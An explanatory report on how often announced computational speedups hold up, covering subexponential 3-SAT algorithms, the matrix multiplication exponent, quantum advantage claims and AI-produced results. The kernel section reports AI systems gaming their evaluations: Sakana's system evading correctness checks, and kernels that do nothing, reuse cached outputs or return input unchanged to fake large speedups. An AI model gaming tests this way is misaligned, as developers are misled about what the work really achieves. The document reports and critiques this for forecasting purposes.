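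These estimates are optimistic because the real constants are not 1. If the constant were 2, the first crossover would move from 2^16 to 2^256. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider did not guess the constants but used the refutation paper's own parameter choices to compute the input size at which the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. For the tensor-network route in that paper's Appendix D, the algorithm tries every assignment on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

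| Algorithm | Compared with | Size needed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formula, constant set to 1 | 2^n | 2^16 variables |
| OpenAI's formula, constant set to 1 | 1.307^n | about 2^558 variables |
| OpenAI, Appendix D | Exhaustive search | at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, main text | Exhaustive search | at least 2^(10^10) variables |
| Anthropic, one clause per variable | Best older methods | 2^33,858 clauses |
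| The same, after Majdoddin's changes | Best older methods | about 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic, any formula | Best older methods | 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| The same, after Majdoddin's changes (estimate) | Best older methods | 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |

Neither company suggested running its algorithm. Beating 1.307^n would not be enough to make an algorithm useful, because that figure is a guarantee for the worst inputs. Programs that solve real puzzles use conflict-driven clause learning, which guesses settings, follows the consequences, and turns each contradiction into a new clause that prevents the same mistake. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) notes that this method often works very efficiently in practice, although some inputs still take exponential time. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026)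 that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

### What changed anyway

The refutation left every lower bound that assumed ETH or its strong version unproven, and some of those bounds were false. ETH had implied that Vertex Cover has no subexponential algorithm, and it now has one. Researchers had also used ETH to show that no algorithm could solve Cluster Editing in time subexponential in k. This problem asks whether adding or deleting at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm, but it works by turning the problem into 3-SAT, so it is no more practical than the 3-SAT algorithms.

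Many of the lower bounds that lost their proofs are probably still true. The best method for the travelling salesman problem still takes about 2^n steps, because translating the problem into 3-SAT uses too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution has to be a connected part of a network. The natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables, which makes the exponent in the new bound grow faster than n, so there is no speedup.

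Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It says that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, which rules out 2^(n^0.99), for example. The new algorithms are much slower than that, since √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. Most results that relied on ETH still hold under the 1990 assumption, with slightly weaker bounds. For the travelling salesman problem with cities in the plane, ETH ruled out running times of 2^(o(√n)), where the exponent grows more slowly than √n, while the 1990 assumption rules out 2^(n^0.49). Results that depended on a logarithmic factor in the exponent are lost. Brunner and colleagues contrast this modest loss with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant".

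The refutation is also evidence about how far to trust expert confidence. About two years earlier, Bill Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post calling ETH and two assumptions about easier problems "widely believed". The two were that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero (3SUM) takes about n² steps, and that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network (APSP) takes about n³. Gasarch published the draft in November as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after all three assumptions had been refuted. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, had turned out to be true.

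The main evidence for the three refuted hypotheses was that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which Gasarch's draft had already conceded was not mathematical evidence. The two new polynomial algorithms take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM algorithm saves about 1%, before counting constant factors. The experts were wrong that no improvement was possible, but anyone who used their opinion to predict which computations would become feasible in 2026 would have been right.

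### The matrix multiplication exponent

Another of OpenAI's October results has the same status. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying this repeatedly takes about n^2.81 steps. Researchers have been lowering the exponent since. In August 2026 *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, by Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, lowered the upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. OpenAI's model then proved in 13 pages that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25.

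Proving a lower exponent need not produce a method that anyone can use. Strassen's method starts with 2 × 2 blocks, but a method for N × N blocks does nothing for smaller matrices, and the best exponents are limits that such methods approach as N grows. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October release, notes that the original proof was non-constructive and gave "no competitive finite matrix size". Later that month, Shpilka (2026) supplied an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*. Even ignoring constant factors, going from 2.371 to 2.25 would save only a factor of about three for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices.

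*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed this on 24 November with a 111-page proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, and that a proof checker has verified part of it. The proof overturns the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2 and means that future work can improve the constants but not the exponent.

Lipton's term "galactic" fits such methods because they are faster only on inputs too large to exist on Earth. The inputs on which the 3-SAT algorithms are faster would not fit even in a galaxy. The 3-SAT speedup is exponential and the matrix speedup only polynomial, so a larger asymptotic gain does not imply a crossover at smaller inputs.

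### Whether later versions could become practical

First versions of algorithms are often impractical and later improved, but sometimes the practical successor is a different algorithm. Linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities, is an example. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves it in polynomial time, but the method was too slow to compete with the simplex method, which most people used even though it can take exponential time. Five years later Narendra Karmarkar found a different algorithm, an interior-point method that was polynomial and also fast in practice, and commercial solvers now use its descendants.

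Matrix multiplication is the counterexample. In 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd reached an exponent of 2.376, and decades of work on their approach produced lower exponents but no practical program. Software still uses the method taught in school, sometimes with Strassen's algorithm for large matrices.

So far the 3-SAT algorithms look more like matrix multiplication. Within days of the announcement, Majdoddin, working with Claude models, lowered the crossover for Anthropic's algorithm from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. That is a large improvement, but 2^420 is about 10^126, and that figure holds only for formulas with as many clauses as variables. At 4.26 clauses per variable, close to where random formulas are hardest, the crossover fell from 2^552,042 to 2^10,766.

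Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm that works by merging rows and columns of a grid, as Anthropic's does, can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. This is because e falls only as 1/√(log K). General 3-SAT needs e to be around 1/10,000, which makes log K about 10^8. If e fell as 1/√K instead, K itself would need to be only about 10^8. This limit doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, but that algorithm's constant is 100 to 10,000 times too large, and Majdoddin's most optimistic estimate of its crossover is still near 2^370,000. A usable version of Anthropic's approach would need building blocks that link three or more merged groups at once. No known construction has them, and Majdoddin argues that even these would not be enough.

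## Counting the record

Nobody keeps a full list of announced speedups and what became of each, which would help a forecaster estimate how often they survive. LaRose's list covers only hardware experiments and stops in 2024. The Quantum Advantage Tracker opened only in November 2025, and according to the news site PostQuantum, the tracker presents its entries as candidates for further testing without ruling on them. Woeginger's list covers only P versus NP and ends in 2016. Many wrong algorithms presumably go unrecorded because a colleague finds the mistake before anyone posts the paper.

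The table below lists the claims discussed so far that announced a specific speedup for a specific task. It leaves out molecular ground states, because chemists still disagree about which molecules, if any, would show an exponential gain. It also leaves out polynomial improvements, such as the new matrix multiplication exponent, except for three rows marked with an asterisk, which help compare how long claims last. The final column gives the time from the announcement until someone published an error in the claim, a matching method or a confirmation. If no one has, it gives how long the claim has stood. For experiments, "unmatched" and "usable" have the same answer, because each claim concerns a problem size that a machine has already run.

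| Claim | Date | Kind | Correct | Unmatched | Usable | Time to the decisive check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's problem | 1994 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes, proven | No | Proof came with the claim |
| Factoring | 1994 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Not yet | None in 32 years |
| Simulating quantum dynamics | 1996 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Disputed | None in 30 years |
| Glued trees | 2003 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes, proven | No | Proof came with the claim |
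| Sparse linear systems | 2008 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Not yet | None in 18 years |
| Clustering | 2013 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | No | No | 5 years |
| Max-E3LIN2* | Dec 2014 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | No | No | 5 months |
| Graph isomorphism | Nov 2015 | Classical algorithm | Yes, after a repair | Yes | No | 14 months |
| Recommendations | Mar 2016 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | No | No | 27 months |
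| Eldar and Shor's lattice algorithm | 2016 | Quantum algorithm | No | – | – | About a day |
| Short-path optimization* | 2018 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | No | No | 8 years |
| Short integer solutions | 2021 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | No | No | 4 years |
| Yamakawa and Zhandry's problem | 2022 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes, proven for a black box | No | Proof came with the claim |
| Chen's lattice algorithm | Apr 2024 | Quantum algorithm | No | – | – | 8 days |
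| Optimal polynomial intersection | 2024 | Quantum algorithm | Yes | Yes | Not yet | None in 2 years |
| Attack on HAWK* | Jul 2026 | Classical algorithm | Yes | Yes | Probably | 1 day |
| 3-SAT in subexponential time | Oct 2026 | Classical algorithm | Yes, machine-checked | Yes | No | Proof came with the claim |
| Google, random circuit, 53 qubits | Oct 2019 | Experiment | Yes | No | No | 2 years (weak), 4 years 8 months (full) |
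| USTC and Xanadu, four photon experiments | Dec 2020 to Apr 2023 | Experiment | Yes | No | No | 6 weeks to 30 months |
| USTC, random circuits, 56 and 60 qubits | Jun and Sep 2021 | Experiment | Yes | Challenged | Challenged | None in 5 years |
| Google, random circuits, 67 and 70 qubits | Apr 2023 | Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in 3½ years |
| IBM, model of a magnet | Jun 2023 | Experiment | Yes | No | No | 12 days |
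| D-Wave, magnetic materials | Mar 2024 | Experiment | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | 12 months to the first reply |
| USTC and Quantinuum, three random circuits, 56 to 98 qubits | 2024 to 2026 | Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | None so far |
| Google, Quantum Echoes | Oct 2025 | Experiment | Yes | Debated | Debated | None in 14 months |
| BlueQubit, peaked circuit | Oct 2025 | Experiment | Yes | No | No | 4 months |
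| Algorithmiq, mixed material | Nov 2025 | Experiment | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in 13 months |
| IBM and Chicago, line and ring circuits | 2026 | Experiment | Yes | No | No | 3 weeks; under 4 months |

Fourteen of the algorithms were claimed to give an exponential speedup. Twelve of those claims (86%) are correct, nine (64%) are also unmatched, and none is indisputably usable.

These percentages are weak evidence about the next announcement, because they depend heavily on which results are listed and how they are grouped. Adding Woeginger's 61 failed proofs that P = NP would cut the share of correct claims from 86% to 16%. Chia and colleagues also matched quantum algorithms for low-rank linear systems, support vector machines and semidefinite programs. Listing those three separately would reduce the unmatched share from 64% to 53%, although a single method matched them all.

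### Eleven experiments and three rates

LaRose's eleven hardware claims make a better sample, because the list was meant to include every experiment up to 2024, whether or not its claim held up. LaRose counts one Google paper from April 2023 twice, once for a 67-qubit circuit and once for a 70-qubit one, and does not list Quantinuum's 2024 experiment.

With so few cases, the plain fraction of survivors is a poor estimate. If all eleven claims had failed, it would be zero, which would imply that no future claim could succeed. A standard remedy, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is to estimate the survival rate as

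(s + 1)/(n + 2),

where n is the number of claims and s the number that survived. The formula follows from assuming that, before seeing any data, every survival rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After s survivals and n − s failures, the weight on each p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(n−s). The average of p under those weights is

∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

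In effect, the formula adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary failure to the record. With no data it gives a probability of 1/2, and with zero survivors in eleven it gives 1/13, or about 8%.

| What counts as failure | Survivors | Plain share | Estimated rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any serious challenge | 3 of 11 | 27% | 31% | 12–53% |
| Weak refutation or worse | 5 of 11 | 45% | 46% | 25–68% |
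| Full refutation only | 9 of 11 | 82% | 77% | 56–93% |

The last column gives the range that contains the true rate with a probability of 90%, if the eleven outcomes are independent.

The jump from 46% to 77% comes entirely from the four experiments with photons. The classical program by Oh and colleagues took 62 minutes to draw ten million samples, while each experiment had run for a few minutes, so LaRose called the refutations weak. Hangleiter counts the experiments as simulated, which is the more natural reading if the question is whether the task is beyond classical computers.

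### Fewer than eleven independent cases

The outcomes are not independent. One paper brought down all four photon experiments, and one paper announced two of the three claims that LaRose lists as unrefuted. Counting each of those groups once leaves seven cases:

| What counts as failure | Eleven claims | Seven cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any serious challenge | 31% | 33% (2 of 7) |
| Weak refutation or worse | 46% | 56% (4 of 7) |
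| Full refutation only | 77% | 67% (5 of 7) |

The estimates move by ten points at most, but the uncertainty grows. For the strictest standard the 90% range widens from 12–53% to 11–60%.

Even seven is a generous count, because some of the claims are closely related. USTC announced its 56-qubit and 60-qubit circuits ten weeks apart, using two versions of the same processor. Every random-circuit claim also assumes that nobody will find a simulation method that avoids exponential growth in the size of the largest table. If someone found one, the claims for the Google, USTC and Quantinuum circuits could all fail in the same week, as those for the photon experiments did.

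### Claims that are still at risk

LaRose's labels give each claim's status as of 2024, and a claim that was unrefuted then can still be refuted. D-Wave's claim went unchallenged for a year, until Tindall and colleagues posted tensor-network simulations in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks* (2025).

According to the trade publication Quantum Computing Report, when *Science* published that work in May 2026, D-Wave objected that the classical method had not attempted the biclique layout, in which each qubit connects to many others. D-Wave also said the method had not reached the largest three-dimensional sizes or produced the more complicated fourth-order measurements, and that it broke down when the qubits were strongly coupled.

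Some of these gaps have since narrowed. *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (Wiersema, 2026) used a variational method, as Mauron and Carleo had, to simulate all four of D-Wave's layouts, including the biclique. Where accurate enough reference results existed, its errors were about the same as the annealer's, around 5%, though it did worse on the larger versions of one three-dimensional layout. It also agreed closely with the annealer on a 72-qubit biclique problem that no similar method had managed to simulate. Wiersema cites another approximation that reproduces a fourth-order quantity for bicliques with little computation. D-Wave's largest problems have more than 560 qubits, so the claimed speedup has not been refuted for its hardest cases.

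That is at least a serious challenge. It leaves two of LaRose's eleven claims unchallenged, both from the same Google paper, and gives an estimated rate of 3/13, or 23%. The middle rate has also fallen, because Hangleiter now considers USTC's 56-qubit circuit within reach of simulation, which fits LaRose's definition of a weak refutation. Four surviving claims would give a middle rate of 38%, or 31% if D-Wave's claim also counts as weakly refuted.

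Older claims have had more time to fail, so age needs to be considered separately. Ten of LaRose's eleven claims are now more than three years old. By LaRose's labels, one of the ten had been at least weakly refuted within a month, two within a year, four within two years and six within three. Four of the six failures therefore came after the first year. Most experimental claims announced in 2025 and 2026 are still younger than earlier claims were when they failed, so their record will look too good for some time.

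### Famous claims and good stories

People who write classical simulations choose their targets partly by publicity. Miles Stoudenmire, who worked with Tindall on the D-Wave problem, recalled thinking "Why not pick this one that has a big claim attached to it?" in the Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy,' Opens New Research Directions* (2026). A famous claim is therefore more likely to have a recorded failure than an equally strong obscure one. An obscure claim can stand for years because nobody has tried to beat it, as the short integer solution speedup did even though a 2007 paper already contained a classical answer to its simplest case.

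This bias does little harm to most forecasters, because the claims that reach them are mostly famous ones, like those on LaRose's list. It would matter to someone who applied the same rates to a little-known algorithm, because surviving the same number of years would be weaker evidence for that algorithm than for factoring.

People also write more about claims that fail than about claims that survive. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, review experiments by IBM, D-Wave and Google, concentrating on cases where someone demonstrated or attempted an efficient classical simulation. Anyone who took these cases as a random sample would conclude that nearly every claim is challenged. The Simons Foundation, which runs the institute where Tindall and Stoudenmire work, used "overturns" in its headline about a claim still in dispute.

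Companies have the opposite incentive. IBM (2026) opened its July announcement of Algorithmiq's result by saying that the simulation was still competing with the leading classical methods eight months after its debut on the tracker. Surviving eight months is real evidence, but four of the six failures in LaRose's list took longer.

### How long claims last before they fail

Errors in proofs are usually found fastest, because a reader needs only the paper to find them. The error in Eldar and Shor's algorithm took about a day to find and the one in Chen's took eight days, although the mistake in Babai's running-time analysis took fourteen months.

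Rival algorithms take much longer to appear, because someone has to decide to look for one and then have an idea. The Max-E3LIN2 advantage lasted five months, the recommendation speedup more than two years, the short integer solution speedup four years and the clustering speedup five. A first month without challenges is therefore some evidence that a proof is correct, but hardly any evidence about whether a faster classical method exists.

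Experiments fall in between but vary widely. Classical simulation caught up with IBM's 2023 experiment in 12 days, with the first Chicago circuit in three weeks, and with BlueQubit's peaked circuit in four months. In October 2025 BlueQubit reported that a Quantinuum machine had found the circuit's hidden string in about two hours, and extrapolated that its own classical method would take 3.2 million years. By February 2026, according to IBM, new classical methods were solving BlueQubit's problems in times ranging from seconds to an hour. Even at an hour, the estimate was too high by a factor of 28 billion, a larger error than Google's in 2019.

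The date of a failure can also be hard to pin down. LaRose's history of Google's 2019 experiment includes these steps:

| Date | Classical time for the 53-qubit circuit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | 10,000 years | Google's estimate |
| Feb 2020 | 195 days | Estimate |
| May 2020 | 12 hours | Estimate, assuming perfect hardware efficiency |
| Mar 2021 | 5 days | Run, but the samples were correlated |
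| Nov 2021 | 15 hours | Run, with independent samples |
| Jun 2024 | 86 seconds | Run, with three times as many samples as Google's |

How long Google's Sycamore claim lasted depends on what counts as failure. IBM objected two days before Google's official announcement, because a draft of the paper had leaked a month earlier, so by that measure the time to failure is negative. If failure requires a classical computer to run faster than Sycamore, it came in June 2024, nearly five years after the announcement. Even that date is late, since the researchers had finished the work in August 2023. The times for the photon experiments range from six weeks to 30 months only because the experiments had different dates and one paper by Oh's team answered them all, so they reflect when that paper was published rather than how strong each claim was.

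LaRose says Google helped its critics work faster by publishing its exact circuits and samples. A claim based on private data might survive longer even if the experiment is no harder to simulate.

All these times are biased downwards, because the table cannot include failures that have not happened yet. If someone found a fast classical factoring method tomorrow, the table would gain a failure that took 32 years.

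### How often large jumps are real

Failure rates measure how often announced speedups fail. Two surveys instead provide a base rate for large jumps that really happened. They cannot give the chance that an announced jump is real, because neither counted the announced jumps that failed.

The 113 algorithm problems mentioned earlier, of which 14% had improved dramatically and around half very little, come from Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). They grouped all the known methods for each problem into a family, took the families from 57 textbooks in 11 areas of computer science, and traced improvements through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case running time. On average, a family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

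About 15 algorithm families improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because a problem that first took exponential time later took polynomial time. That is about one family every five years over the eight decades the data cover. In a separate analysis that counted individual steps, 7% of cases had gone from exponential to polynomial time.

About 35 families (31%) began with an exponential algorithm. If all 15 of the great improvers were among them, more than 40% of these problems later became feasible. But the first algorithm was often brute force that nobody had yet tried to improve. For example, finding the search tree with the fastest look-ups takes exponential time if one tries every tree. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about n³ steps, and in the same year T. C. Hu and Alan Tucker reduced it to about n log n. A speedup over brute force in a young subject is much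 easier to believe than one over a method that experts have been improving for decades.

Sherry and Thompson also checked whether algorithms with better growth rates had worse constant factors. They could reconstruct step counts for 65% of the families and found almost no systematic increase in the constants. Where a polynomial method had replaced an exponential one, the constants had shrunk by 28% on average. This looks more encouraging for practical use than the 3-SAT result, whose constants are hopelessly large, but the sample favors algorithms that get into textbooks and have constants that can be worked out. Sherry and Thompson warn that the missing families may have larger constants, citing fast matrix multiplication as an example.

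Their scoring rules would also have given the 3-SAT algorithm no credit, because they count an improvement as zero when both the old and new methods are far too slow to run at a given size. Even with the hidden constant set to 1, OpenAI's formula gives about 2^967,000 steps for a million variables.

The study excluded quantum algorithms and methods that give approximate answers, and its data end in 2019. Progress had already slowed by then, with 34% of existing families improving in the 1970s and smaller shares in later decades. The rate of one transformative speedup every five years therefore describes human researchers working on textbook problems, and AI systems that produce hundreds of results in a day could make it obsolete.

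The second survey covers technology in general. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measured how far a new record jumped ahead of its trend, in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stands at 600. If the next record, five years later, is 800, then 100 years' worth of progress has arrived in five years, a jump of 95 years.

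The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and transatlantic travel. Twenty trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In 12 of the 38 trends (32%), a jump of more than a hundred years also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Ten events accounted for all of these jumps, which made up 1.4% of new data points. Neither of the trends closest to AI, image recognition up to 2012 and chess programs, had a jump of even ten years.

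The 32% is too high for technology as a whole because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora, and calls its result a loose upper bound. The 32% also covers each trend's whole history, sometimes centuries long. The chance of a jump in any one year was far lower, about 0.1% per trend.

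The size of a jump depends heavily on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight, but the group found no clear progress in energy per dollar. Similarly, the 3-SAT result outdid four decades of gradual improvement in the running-time exponent in one step, but it produced no jump in the size of the largest puzzle that anyone can solve.

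## Announced breakthroughs in AI before outside checks

The 3-SAT result is an unusual AI announcement because it concerns a growth rate. AI forecasters more often read that a computation runs a fixed number of times faster, that a new architecture beats much larger models, or that a model has solved an open problem. The same levels of survival apply to these claims, with small changes. A reported gain is correct if the measurement was sound, unmatched if the gain persists when compared with a well-tuned rival, and usable if it appears in a whole training run or a working product.

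Claimed AI breakthroughs are often harder for outsiders to check than a proof. Repeating a large training run can require private code and thousands of GPUs, so the first independent tests usually cover only what the developer chose to release.

### Kernels that did nothing

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and few engineers write them well. The system used several language models to translate operations from PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library, into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for writing kernels. It tested the results for correctness and speed, then gave the best ones back to the models and prompted them to write faster versions.

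Sakana said that its kernels ran common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times faster, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave a median speedup of only 1.34 over all 250 test tasks. For complete neural networks, the median was 1.29, but it was 0.92 against PyTorch's own compiler, so the typical AI-written network was slower.

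Four days after the release, once outsiders had failed to reproduce the speedups, Sakana admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, by the team behind the test suite, describes several tricks of this sort. In one, the kernel does nothing, and the test reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier result, so the answer is right and arrives almost instantly. In another, the model writes a real kernel but calls an existing library instead of running it. According to Halfacree, Sakana had caught its system reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run before the release and had thrown those results out, but this did not lead it to the other loopholes.

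Sakana's researchers then rebuilt the evaluation. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a new version of the system on 200 of the tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 after they excluded the tasks with loopholes. The evaluation group METR had already flagged about 40 tasks in the suite. In some, the baseline was needlessly slow PyTorch code, and in others the outputs were so small or so uniform that a wrong kernel could pass. If about 40 tasks were excluded, that fifth of the tasks averaged a nearly tenfold speedup and produced most of the apparent gain.

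Even the real part of a large speedup may be due more to an inefficient baseline than to the new kernel. One of Sakana's headline examples, a 57-fold gain, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has nonzero entries only along its diagonal. This only rescales each row, so it takes N² multiplications for N × N matrices, while a general routine does N³. A program that skips the unnecessary work can be dozens of times faster without any clever engineering. When the new kernel does the same arithmetic as the old one, the chip's peak speed limits the gain. If the old kernel already reaches 20% of that peak, the new one can be at most five times faster.

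AI systems have since become much better at this work, and some now beat kernels that experts wrote by hand, but exploits continue. *JustGoal* (2026) cites a kernel by GPT-5.5 for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. For the array sizes in the test, the kernel returned its input unchanged, which gave an apparent 374-fold speedup. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with reported speedups above 1,000-fold, in which a kernel could save its first output and return it on every later call. Its developers now write the evaluation rules themselves but don't read the kernel code, so they depend on the rules to prevent exploits.

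### A faster part of a slow whole

A real speedup in one kernel shortens a full training run by a smaller percentage, because the rest of the run takes as long as before. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, its system that uses language models to search for better programs, found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This made that kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

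From these figures one can work out how much of the training time the kernel took. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast finishes in 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of the time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving is 1% of the whole run, the kernel took about 0.01/0.187, or 5.3%, of it. (If "23%" meant the cut in running time, the share would be 4.3%.)

In general, if a part takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

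1/(1 − p + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the run | Part 1.23 times faster | Part 10 times faster | Part 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 5.26 | 9.17 |

The limit shown in the top row also applies to exponential speedups. If AlphaEvolve had cut the kernel's time to zero, Gemini's training would have become less than 6% faster. An announcement that gives only the speedup of one part leaves out the number a forecaster needs most, which is the speedup of the whole. The 1% saving would still be worth a million dollars on a run that cost $100 million, and AlphaEvolve took days to do work that had taken experts weeks.

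### Optimizers and weak baselines

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training data. The usual one, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately, while newer ones such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and use its structure. Several papers have reported optimizers that train models twice as fast as AdamW, which would halve the compute for an entire training run.

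These claims usually fail because the baseline was badly tuned, much as a poor classical algorithm can make a quantum algorithm look faster than it is. The best-known early example is *No Train No Gain* (2023). It tested two new optimizers, Lion and Sophia, along with methods that save time by skipping or reusing layers or by choosing which examples to learn from. Each method got the same compute budget as an ordinary baseline. Training works best when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model, shrinks almost to zero by the end. The new methods' gains vanished once the baseline's learning rate was set to shrink this way within the budget.

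*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) re-tested 11 optimizers and found speedups very different from those originally reported. It attributes much of the difference to how the AdamW baselines were set up. The experiments behind Sophia's claim used a low peak learning rate for AdamW, probably because of lower-quality training data and imperfect shuffling. Other papers that reported a twofold speedup used similar baselines. In one comparison that favoured Muon, neither model's learning rate had fully decayed. The paper also cites a finding that Muon is only 1.1 to 1.2 times as data-efficient as AdamW. At 1.15 times, Muon would need 13% less training data than AdamW to reach the same result, compared with 50% less for a true twofold gain.

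Muon has survived better than the methods of 2023. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared SOAP, Muon and AdamW at the scale of billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, matching the typical size of their updates so that none had an unfair learning rate. SOAP and Muon consistently beat AdamW and stayed stable on batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts Muon's advantage in large-scale pretraining at about twofold and notes that the developers of the Kimi K2 models use it. When it tested the optimizers on fine-tuning, the much smaller job of adapting a finished model, it found no large difference in the judged quality of the results.

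So the claimed improvement has held up, but its size is still in dispute. Part of the disagreement may be over which version is called Muon. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the original Muon code does not apply weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, to the matrices it optimizes, and that a variant that does is called D-Muon. The twofold figure comes from a version with weight decay.

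The size of a gain can also depend on whether researchers measure it in training steps or in hours. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) trained diffusion models and found that the optimizers Muon and SOAP ended with a loss, or prediction error, 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon and 1.72 times as long with SOAP. Their lead was considerably smaller when measured by running time, though both still reached a lower final loss than AdamW could in the same time.

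*Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), which introduces an optimizer called FOAM, gives these results for a language model with 760 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Loss on held-out text | Time per step (AdamW = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.847 | 1 |
| Muon | 2.806 | 1.15 |
| SOAP | 2.791 | 2.31 |
| FOAM | 2.796 | 1.17 |

SOAP has the lowest loss, but it takes more than twice as long per step and keeps 4.5 times as much data in memory as AdamW. After accounting for its fewer steps, Muon took 4% less time than AdamW on a 124-million-parameter model and 5% more on this one. FOAM's inventors ran this comparison, so the FOAM row deserves more caution than the others until someone else repeats the comparison.

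Growth rates matter most in a language model's attention operation, which relates each word of a text to the others. The work grows with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times the work. Researchers have proposed many approximate versions that grow more slowly, but Tri Dao and colleagues observed when they introduced FlashAttention in 2022 that these often save no time in practice. FlashAttention keeps the quadratic growth and computes the exact answer, but moves less data between the GPU's slow and fast memory. Dao's team used it to train the language model BERT-large 15% faster than the record at the time. Recent gains have also come from faster implementations. *JustGoal* reports that an Nvidia system has produced attention kernels that outperform expert versions in some of the configurations tested.

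### An architecture that got credit for a training method

A new architecture can produce a real result even when the explanation for that result is wrong. In June 2025 the Singapore laboratory Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has only 27 million parameters, but Sapient reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver works out the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples. The model has a slow module for planning and a fast one for details, a design Sapient said was inspired by the brain. The abstract of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) called it a potential "transformative advancement toward universal computation", and posts about it drew more than four million views.

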